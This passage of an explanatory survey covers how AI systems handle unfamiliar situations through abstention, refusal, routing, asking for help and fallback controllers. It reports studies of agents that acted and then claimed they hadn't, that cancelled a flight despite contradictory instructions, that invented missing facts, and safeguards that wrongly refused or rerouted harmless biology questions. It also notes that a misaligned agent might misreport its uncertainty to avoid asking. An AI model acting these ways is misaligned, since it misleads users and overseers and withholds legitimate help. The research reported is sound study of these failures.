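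Abstention can make this worse. Suppose there are ten such patients. The model confidently misses four of them. It is unsure about the other six and gets four of those right, so its accuracy for the group is 40%. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, its accuracy on the answers it still gives is zero, because only the four confident misses are left. The six abstentions may well help if a doctor looks at those X-rays, but no doctor is prompted to check the four missed patients.

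In the experiments, abstaining more often raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, declining to answer half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On CelebA, where models identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Jones and colleagues also compared each model with an imaginary one that makes the same number of right and wrong predictions but spreads them at random. The real models did worse on the worst group than the imaginary ones.

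One remedy is to train models to be about equally accurate across groups when answering everything, before letting them abstain. In tests, abstention then improved accuracy in every group. The method needs group labels during training, so it offers less protection to people whose situation the designers didn't anticipate.

### Do current models know when to abstain?

Kamath and colleagues studied answerable questions that the model might get wrong. Other questions, like the one about the dog, have no good answer as written. AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 of these from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary detail, some rest on a false premise, and some have no known answer.

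Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Size hardly helped. The Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. Training in step-by-step reasoning reduced correct abstention by an average of 24% in two models that the team compared with their versions before that training, even in mathematics and science. The models often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts that were missing from the final answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* likewise found that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. Instructions describing when to abstain helped, without causing many more abstentions on answerable questions.

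The way developers score models may be part of the explanation. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy-based evaluations reward unwarranted guessing. In Chow's terms, a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank sets *c* to 1. The confidence threshold for answering is then zero, so a model should always guess to maximize its score. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that confident falsehoods are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

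Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. An abstention earns *t* points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. This is Chow's rule with *c* = 1 − *t*, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. Moon (2026) recounts in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that four leading models in a case study abstained more as *t* rose. But with *t* at 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained.

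Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With *t* at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention depended on the wording and hardly at all on the stakes, so a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is weighing risk.

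These were small models, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence? (2026)* found similar behaviour in models of varied ability, which kept answering almost every question even when the penalty for errors was so high that the best policy was to abstain on most of them.

If a model doesn't apply a threshold, the software around it can. Moon took each model's estimate of whether its answer was right, corrected it using questions with known answers, and let the answer through only if the corrected estimate exceeded *t*. When Moon fitted the correction on the test questions themselves, this method did better than the "I abstain" line at *t* = 0.5. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse than the "I abstain" line at *t* = 0.75. Confidence estimates can still become less reliable on new questions, six years after Kamath and colleagues'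 experiment.

Mistakes matter more when language models work as agents, meaning that they act through software tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other is nearly identical but has one problem, such as contradictory instructions or a broken tool, and the agent should decline it or ask for clarification. An agent must handle both tasks correctly to get a pair right, so one that always acts or always declines gets none right.

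The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at declining than at acting. Successive Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly by abstaining better, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at acting and worse at abstaining. The study predates the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest models now in use.

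Under Chow's rule, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would change something than when it would only make a report wrong. But the models correctly declined 58.5% of the flawed tasks that involved such a change, compared with 61.8% of those that asked only for information. Seven models also cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent acted and then claimed it hadn't, which harms the user and also misinforms them.

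Instructions to robots produce similar failures. *The Yes-Man Syndrome (2026)* tested six vision-language models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, and 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Giving models in the GPT-5.4 family more reasoning effort lowered their abstention rates, possibly because it helps them construct a plausible plan when they should abstain.

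On this evidence, a designer who wants a system to stop in situations beyond its competence can't leave the decision entirely to the model. An external monitor can enforce the stop, but its score may be unreliable in the same unfamiliar conditions.

### Refusals, partial answers and weaker models

Deployed language models also decline requests that look dangerous. The same two errors are possible here. A model that answers when it should have declined helps an attacker, and one that declines unnecessarily turns away someone with a legitimate purpose. Companies have tried three ways of declining, which differ mostly in what legitimate users receive.

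A person who gets a full refusal learns only that the model won't help. Refusal can also be a poor safeguard, because it depends on how the model interprets the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the blunter one outright.

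Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, is to judge the output. The model learns to answer fully when a request is harmless, to give only general guidance when the details would be dangerous, and to refuse with an explanation and safer suggestions when even general guidance would break the rules. During training, each response gets a score *s* for compliance with the written safety policy and a score *h* for helpfulness. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A detailed but dangerous answer might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe outline with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6. Training therefore favors the most helpful safe response.

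Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Outside reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its mistakes were also less severe. In automated grading, it gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though these answers were probably less harmful.

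An attacker can exploit a partial answer by starting from the safe outline and pressing for details. Users also may not realize that a general answer has left something out, whereas an open refusal with an explanation makes this clear. The published results measure helpfulness, which can't be converted into a false-alarm rate.

Routing hands the request to a different model. Anthropic introduced it for Claude Fable 5 in its June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen for requests related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to copying the model's abilities. When they flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic says it tells the user every time. The company made the classifiers cautious and acknowledged that they would flag some harmless requests.

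Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct alarms, but if almost all sessions are harmless, the share of harmless sessions that trigger a safeguard can't be much above 5%. For example, if 999 of 1,000 sessions are harmless and the safeguards trigger in 50, at least 49 of the alarms are false, but they affect only about 5% of the harmless sessions.

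That average covers large differences between users. Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, so a biologist could trigger the safeguard all day while a novelist never did. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported within days of the launch that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer were going to Opus 4.8. A safeguard with a good average can still fall mostly on one group, as can the confidence thresholds that Jones and colleagues studied.

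Disclosure was less complete than the announcement suggests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting, and that some flagged prompts were refused outright. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's Silent Safeguards* notes that the model's system card (its technical safety report) describes a category of safeguard that isn't among the three listed in the launch post. If users don't know that a safeguard has intervened, they can't rephrase the question, look elsewhere or report a false alarm. They may also mistake the weaker answer for the best available.

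Partial answers and routing both lower *c*, the penalty for an unnecessary abstention. If a useful fallback lowers *c* from 0.2 to 0.05, the confidence that Chow's rule requires for answering rises from 80% to 95%, and a company can justify a more sensitive safeguard. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it calls a response from Opus 4.8 a far better experience than a refusal. The argument works when the danger comes from abilities that the stronger model has and the weaker one lacks. It is much less convincing when the safeguard triggers because the situation is unfamiliar, since a weaker model may understand it even less.

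### When declining does harm

For some people, a refusal could do more harm than a wrong answer. For example, a parent might ask whether the amount of cleaning fluid their child just swallowed is dangerous, and the question might trigger a chemistry classifier. In Chow's terms, *c* may exceed 1 here, in which case the system should respond however unsure it is. A single threshold for all users assumes that *c* is the same for everyone, but a safeguard that detects only the topic of a question can't estimate how much a refusal would harm the person asking.

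Defenders of abstention can answer that a model can decline one thing and still help in other ways. It can decline to estimate toxicity and still tell the parent to call a poison centre at once. It can ask the dog owner for the animal's weight. Companies can also relax a safeguard for people whose purpose they have checked. Anthropic planned to give a small number of biology researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

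These measures help most when the system has correctly identified what kind of problem it faces. They help the parent only if the model identifies the emergency behind a flagged question, and the biologist only if the company already knows who she is. They help least when a stranger makes an unusual but legitimate request.

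## Ask a person or a stronger system for help

By asking a question, a system can learn something it wouldn't learn by declining. If a model asks the dog owner for the animal's weight, it can give the right dose in its next reply. If a drone asks an operator whether it may land in a playground, it can use the answer at the next playground too. On this view, an agent should ask someone who knows more, act on the reply and learn from it, so that it needs help less and less.

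*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is an early source for this idea. Its first suggestion for a system that has detected an unfamiliar input is to ask humans for information, though it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot meets an office pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. To ask a useful question, the robot would have to notice that the pet is the problem. It would also have to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about, because asking about everything new would wear out its supervisor.

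### A pessimist with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent to find out whether asking for help can work even in principle. The agent has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, that can choose an action on its behalf.

The agent starts with a large collection of world models. Each is a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from which actions. The agent gives every model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. At each step it does the following:

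1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. These are the plausible models.
2. It works out how much future reward each possible plan would earn in each plausible model. The lowest of these figures is the plan's worst-case value.
3. It picks the plan with the highest worst-case value.
4. It either follows that plan or defers to the mentor.

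As an invented example, suppose a drone can take its usual route or a shortcut under a bridge, and it has four world models.

| World model | Probability | Value of shortcut | Value of usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the bridge is harmless | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B: the bridge weakens the navigation signal | 25% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C: the bridge blocks the signal | 11% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D: a hidden fault will bring the drone down on any route | 4% | 0 | 0 |

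With β at 0.95, the plausible models are A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 96%. The shortcut has a worst-case value of 0.1 and the usual route 0.6, so the drone prefers the usual route. An agent that maximised its average reward would take the shortcut, which is worth about 0.75 on average, compared with 0.58 for the usual route.

To decide whether to defer, the agent also keeps a set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, weighted by their probabilities, and calculates the value that mentor would get in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. Suppose the drone draws model A and a mentor who takes the shortcut, which gives a value of 0.9. If the margin is 0.1, the drone defers, because 0.9 is more than its worst-case value of 0.6 plus 0.1. If the margin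 is 0.4, it flies the usual route. If the mentor flies under the bridge without trouble, model C becomes less probable. Once C drops out of the plausible set, the drone will take the shortcut by itself.

The agent also defers whenever the highest worst-case value among its plans is zero. With β at 0.97, the plausible set also includes model D, so every plan has a worst-case value of zero and the drone defers.

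Cohen and Hutter proved three things about this agent, assuming the true world is among its models. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor. The probability that it defers falls to zero. And if β is high enough, it probably never causes an unprecedented event unless the mentor chooses the action.

The third result works because of one particular world model. Take any event *E* that a program of limited speed and memory could recognise, such as the drone's first collision with a power line. One of the agent's models matches the true world exactly until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. While *E* has not happened, no observation can favour the true model over this one. As long as the gloomy model stays in the plausible set, any action that would cause *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. If *w* is the probability that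 the agent gave the gloomy model at the start, the chance that the agent ever causes *E* first is at most

(1 − β) ÷ *w*.

Nobody has to tell the agent what *E* is, or even think of *E*. This makes the result attractive, since designers can't list every disaster in advance.

By the same formula, if *w* is one in a million, getting the bound down to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. With β at 0.95, the bound is 50,000, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that it would help to have the mentor make every decision for a long first period, because the true model would gain probability, and so would the gloomy one. The theorem also covers good events, so a sufficiently pessimistic drone leaves anything that hasn't been done before to its mentor, including the first delivery to a new kind of building. In general, no computer could run this agent, and the two long-run results come with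 no estimate of how long the run must be.

### When one mistake can be final

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the world models. Its agent needs only a measure of how similar two situations are. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

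An agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step multiply, so one that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Standard learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink to zero, which still allows the total to grow without limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require regret, the total gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's, to shrink to zero as the number of steps grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to shrink to zero. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

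In general, no agent can both ask rarely and avoid catastrophe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and chooses the right action for each by coin toss, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks must guess in most sections, and it guesses wrong half the time. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long run catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

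Two assumptions rule this case out. The first is local generalisation: if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the loss in safety is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. Suppose the mentor told a drone to land in a wind of 12 metres per second, and *L* is 0.01 per metre per second. Landing at 12.5 then costs at most half a percentage point of safety compared with asking again. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are affordable. (One version of the result also limits how precisely the environment can aim awkward inputs at the agent.)

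The algorithm gives a weight to each candidate policy in the family and uses occasional random questions to shift weight towards those that match the mentor's actions. At each step, the agent draws a candidate and checks whether the mentor has already taken the action it recommends in a nearby situation. If so, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the check for similar situations limits the harm from each mistake. Under the two assumptions, both regret and the rate of questions go to zero.

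An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds where some actions can't be undone. Its simplest case offers two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can work out which is which on its own, but it can find out by asking a mentor once. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so an agent that gets stuck with low reward gets no credit for doing as well as it can from there. The agent's total shortfall over *T* steps is at most *T* + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem. Because that regret goes to zero as *T* grows, so does the average shortfall per step.

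"Goes to zero" can mean very slowly, though. In the second paper, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to

*T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)),

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, an agent in a one-dimensional world gets down to asking on 1% of steps after 100 million steps. In ten dimensions it takes 10^44. These are worst-case bounds, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing data would improve them a lot, since their agent begins with no knowledge at all. They also acknowledge that the algorithm needs what amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has. The theorems establish that asking can be enough. They give a robot's owner little idea of when the questions will stop.

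### Two ways to limit the questions

Practical systems use cruder tools to decide when to ask for help. One of the best known is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model writes several options for a robot's next step and gives each a probability. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the options include both.

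KnowNo decides whether to ask for help by applying conformal prediction, the method that sets alarm thresholds from successful runs, to the robot's options. Suppose the designers collect 99 example scenarios with known right answers and will accept an error rate of 15%. They score each scenario as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option, and they set the threshold at the 85th-lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It carries out the option if only one is left and asks a person to choose if several are, as when the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35.

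In new scenarios from the same source, the robot keeps the right option at least 85% of the time, so it takes the right step at least that often if the person always answers correctly. The guarantee doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks, so a poor planner would reach the same 85% by asking constantly.

It also stops holding when the scenarios change. Suppose the robot moves to a kitchen with a kind of bowl that melts in microwaves, and the language model gives a score of 0.9 to the wrong bowl. That leaves only one option, so the robot acts without asking. Kamath and colleagues measured this overconfidence in question answering. Having a person available doesn't solve the problem, because the robot doesn't ask them for help.

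ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), lets a supervisor set a budget for how often a robot may ask them to intervene. It builds on DAgger, in which an expert corrects a policy in the states the policy reaches. The robot asks for help when a state is novel, meaning that several versions of its policy disagree about what to do, or risky, meaning that a learned estimate of its chance of finishing the task is low. It sets the thresholds for novelty and risk so that roughly the budgeted share of the states it has already visited exceeds them. The robot then trains on the interventions. In a user study, ten people each supervised three robots while doing another task that required concentration, and both the people and the robots performed better than with the next best method.

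A budget limits how often the robot asks its supervisor for help, but it is harder to keep in unfamiliar conditions. If the robot moves to a new building and keeps its old thresholds, far more states may exceed them, and it will ask more often than the budget allows. If it recomputes the thresholds there, it can stay within budget, but only by acting alone in some states where it would previously have asked. A designer can therefore fix either the error rate or the number of questions, but the other will rise when conditions shift.

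Either way, the score has to trigger requests for help at good moments. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) began a line of experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes the 2026 follow-up, which used the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collects it about 95% of the time. When the researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the far wall, because it learned to go right. When the agent asks for help, a mentor takes control for the rest of the level.

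Several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is too subtle a change for them. One of the two best methods asked for help when the agent didn't give any action a high probability. The other asked with a fixed probability at every moment, so an agent that stayed stuck longer was more likely to get help. This second method works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. If pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous, it would be a bad plan to wait until the agent had wasted time.

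The agents in these experiments, like many real ones, also had no contact with the expert during training. They had to learn when to hand over control before seeing what the expert could do. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem.

### Language-model agents that stop to ask

Agents built on language models can ask for help in plain words. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it.

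One would expect this from an agent that asks when it is unsure, but it is weak evidence. Longer tasks offer more occasions to ask, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The reasons for stopping also vary. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for a password or other access it lacked in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked first.

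Benchmarks can test this because their designers know what information is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps in each, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing fact if a question was about one of the gaps. When given all the facts, the four models tested solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When the models had to decide what to ask, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving just under 40%, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5%. On the programming tasks, the best result was about 10%.

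The pass rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. If the gaps are independent, an agent with a 60% chance of filling each of four gaps fills all four only 13% of the time. The share of gaps filled is a fairer measure, and on the database tasks it ranged from 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the programming tasks, no model reached 40%. All four models now have successors, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current models perform.

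The agents also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked questions and filled the gaps with guesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59% of the gaps in the database tasks, but only 36% of its questions were about a real gap. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents by the harmonic mean of the share of gaps found and the share of questions that are relevant, which stays low if either share is low. An agent that fills 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, scores under 15%. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on this score, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. That suggests the skill is trainable and partly general.

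One of their checks bears on the worry from 2016 about not knowing what to ask. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it filled fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only once the agent had started work, so an agent that had to ask all its questions at the outset would miss them.

An agent that has the information to do a task may still need permission. It may know how to delete a folder, for example, but not whether its user would want that. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether ten models act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse, using pairs of scenarios that differ in a single respect, such as whether the action is reversible. When the instructions spelled out the rules for asking, the models' balanced accuracy was 97–100%. The errors came when the user had left the limits of the agent's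 authority vague. Companies should therefore write down when their agents must ask, where they can, although these rules often won't cover unfamiliar situations.

An answer can also fail to settle the question. In the same benchmark, a plain "yes" resolved simple requests for permission 97.5% of the time but was far less reliable when the question was mixed. For example, if an agent asks "Shall I cancel the flight, and which card should get the refund?", "yes" approves the cancellation but doesn't identify the card.

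### Is there a mentor who can help?

Everything so far assumes a mentor who is available, quick and right. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench is designed to be all three. Plaut's theorems assume the same of their mentor, except that they allow for imperfect advice.

Whether help is available depends partly on how many questions arrive at once. Suppose one operator looks after 100 drones, each drone asks one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 50 minutes of work per hour, which one person can just about manage. If a storm triples the number of questions, the work rises to 150 minutes per hour. Unfamiliar conditions often affect a whole fleet at once, so the questions tend to arrive together, as they did from Waymo's robotaxis during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. An average rate of questions that falls towards zero, as in the theorems, does not prevent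 such a peak.

Designers can reduce the load by saving questions for actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Asking before each of those would mean about eight questions per 1,000 actions. (Claude made these classifications, and it couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.)

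Response speed matters most for machines that move. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres while it waits 20 seconds for a reply. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed finding safe actions to take while waiting as an unsolved part of human oversight, and Plaut proposes that the agent do nothing or use a fallback until help arrives. Asking therefore can't replace the other responses in a fast-moving system, because the drone still needs somewhere safe to hover. A coding agent can usually leave a half-finished program overnight while it waits for a reply.

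A stronger AI system could reply in seconds and serve thousands of agents at once. But Plaut points out that a supervising system can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. If its training data resembled the agent's, it may well be wrong in the same cases, and asking it would then only make the agent more confident in its mistake.

People won't necessarily handle new situations better either. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected, a trained crew took over, and the plane crashed. The theorems compare an agent with its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can satisfy them and still be reckless. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

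The way an agent asks for help can affect how safe the answer is. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may be trustworthy when acting but fail to recognise a dangerous plan when someone else proposes it. For example, an experienced pilot who has always avoided a certain approach out of habit might approve it when a drone suggests it. In both lines of theory, the mentor demonstrates what they would do. Many deployed agents instead show the user a plan and request approval, which is quicker for the user but relies on them to recognise danger in a plan they didn't make.

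The agent also has to be willing to ask. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking, and so presents the approach as a way to train agents that want guidance, not to catch those that don't. If an agent doesn't want guidance, a monitor it doesn't control has to raise the alarm.

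## Switch to a backup controller, or return to familiar states

A drone that requests help still has to fly while it waits, and the help may not come. Engineers therefore build responses that a system can carry out alone. It can switch to a simple, well-checked backup controller before it loses control, or it can return to states like those in its training data, where its policy has worked before. Both options are attractive in situations nobody foresaw because neither requires anyone to work out what has gone wrong.

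### A simple controller in reserve

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to Crenshaw (2008), the system switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but a much faster one is too complicated to verify. They can still use the fast one if they let it rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. They also set a timer and check that the output is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the fast program runs out of time or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the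 list instead, so the final list is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

A controller is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead checks where the command would lead. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. If a command might take the system out of that region, the switching logic rejects it and the simple controller takes over. Otherwise the system carries out the command, even though it may not be correct.

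Suppose a drone's simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the drone needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so it is in the recoverable region if the nearest wall is at least 10 metres away. The switching logic checks ten times a second, and the drone travels 1 metre between checks. If the wall is 15 metres away, the drone carries out the complex controller's command, however odd. If the wall is 10.5 metres away, another tenth of a second at the same speed would leave only 9.5 metres, so the simple controller brakes immediately.

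This rule bases the switch on whether the drone could still stop, regardless of how familiar the scene is. Simplex therefore avoids the false alarms that novelty monitors raise when a policy is handling a new situation well.

The region is hard to find. Braking in a straight line has a formula, but most systems have none that simple. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, identifies the region with mathematical proofs that the simple controller will keep the system safe from then on. States the proof doesn't cover might still be recoverable, but the switching logic has to treat them as unrecoverable, so it sometimes switches earlier than necessary.

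Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary one can handle. Sha also requires that faults in the normal controller's software cannot corrupt the secondary controller, and that the secondary controller always runs on time.

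### The F-16's automatic recovery

The F-16 fighter has a similar arrangement to guard against mistakes by the pilot. Sha counts human operators among the components that engineers can't verify. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground. Defence Blog reports that the pilot doesn't need to do anything but can override the system.

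The US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS across its F-16 fleet in 2013, after nearly three decades of development. By July 2020, the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet, so it passed the forecast for lives within about seven years. These figures count only rescues. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of unnecessary pull-ups and the number of crashes the system failed to prevent.

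The F-16's problem is also easier than most. The ground doesn't move, and up is nearly always the safe direction, so one manoeuvre deals with almost any dive. The system takes over only when the predicted path meets the terrain, so pilots can still fly low on purpose. A delivery drone has no manoeuvre that works so widely, since even landing can be dangerous over a busy road.

### Keeping the fallback within reach

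If a drone loses its vision while over the road, it is too late to plan a good landing. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* deals with this by restricting the drone's actions before anything goes wrong. The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

The designers first decide which measurements they can still trust if the neural network fails. Without its camera, a drone may not know where it is, but its internal sensors may still measure its speed and tilt accurately. The designers then define a recovery set, which is a set of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely using only those measurements. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a set, since all it has to do is keep its motors off. (Defining the set in advance leaves out fallbacks that depend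 on interpreting the scene, such as choosing the emptiest of several car parks.)

At each step, the controller computes two plans that must start with the same action. One pursues the task. The other, the fallback, uses only the trusted measurements and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for any wind within known limits and any error in the drone's estimated position up to a set tolerance. If an alarm sounds one step later, the drone has already taken the first step of the fallback and only has to carry out the rest.

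In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road with safe landing ground on both sides. It slowed down and stayed able to land on the near side until it found a plan that would let it land on the far side, and then it crossed. A drone that planned its fallback only after losing its vision crash-landed on the road.

If the designers tolerate large position errors, the drone has to leave wide margins even on a clear day, but it will fall back more often if they tolerate only small ones.

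The fallback also depends on an alarm that sounds when the error exceeds the tolerance. To limit missed alarms instead of false ones, the engineers apply the conformal recipe to runs in which perception fails. They record the monitor's score at the first moment in each run when the error exceeds the tolerance. With 39 such scores, they could sound the alarm whenever a new score reaches the lowest of them. By the same counting argument as for successful runs, the chance of missing a new failure from the same conditions is then at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

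The paper turns this into a guarantee for the whole system. The probability that the drone stays safe throughout a run is at least

1 − δ − 1/(*m* + 1) − *D*.

Here δ is a risk level the engineers choose, *m* is the number of perception failures they have recorded, and *D* measures how much the failures that occur in use differ from the recorded ones, from 0 to 1. With 39 failures and δ at 0.025, the formula gives a guarantee of 95% if *D* is zero, which is slightly more cautious than the direct calculation. If *D* is 0.3, the guarantee drops to 65%.

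The guarantee's weak point is *D*, which is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the engineers collect their data with the same controller, using the drone's true position to trigger the fallback. Otherwise, nobody knows how large *D* is. The guarantee therefore covers only those unfamiliar conditions that the engineers foresaw and sampled, such as rain for a network trained in sunshine.

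The paper's largest test used a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi down a runway. Its network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and the test conditions included night, rain and snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the researchers tested the system on 900 more. The missed-alarm rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with the bound at 5%. With the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

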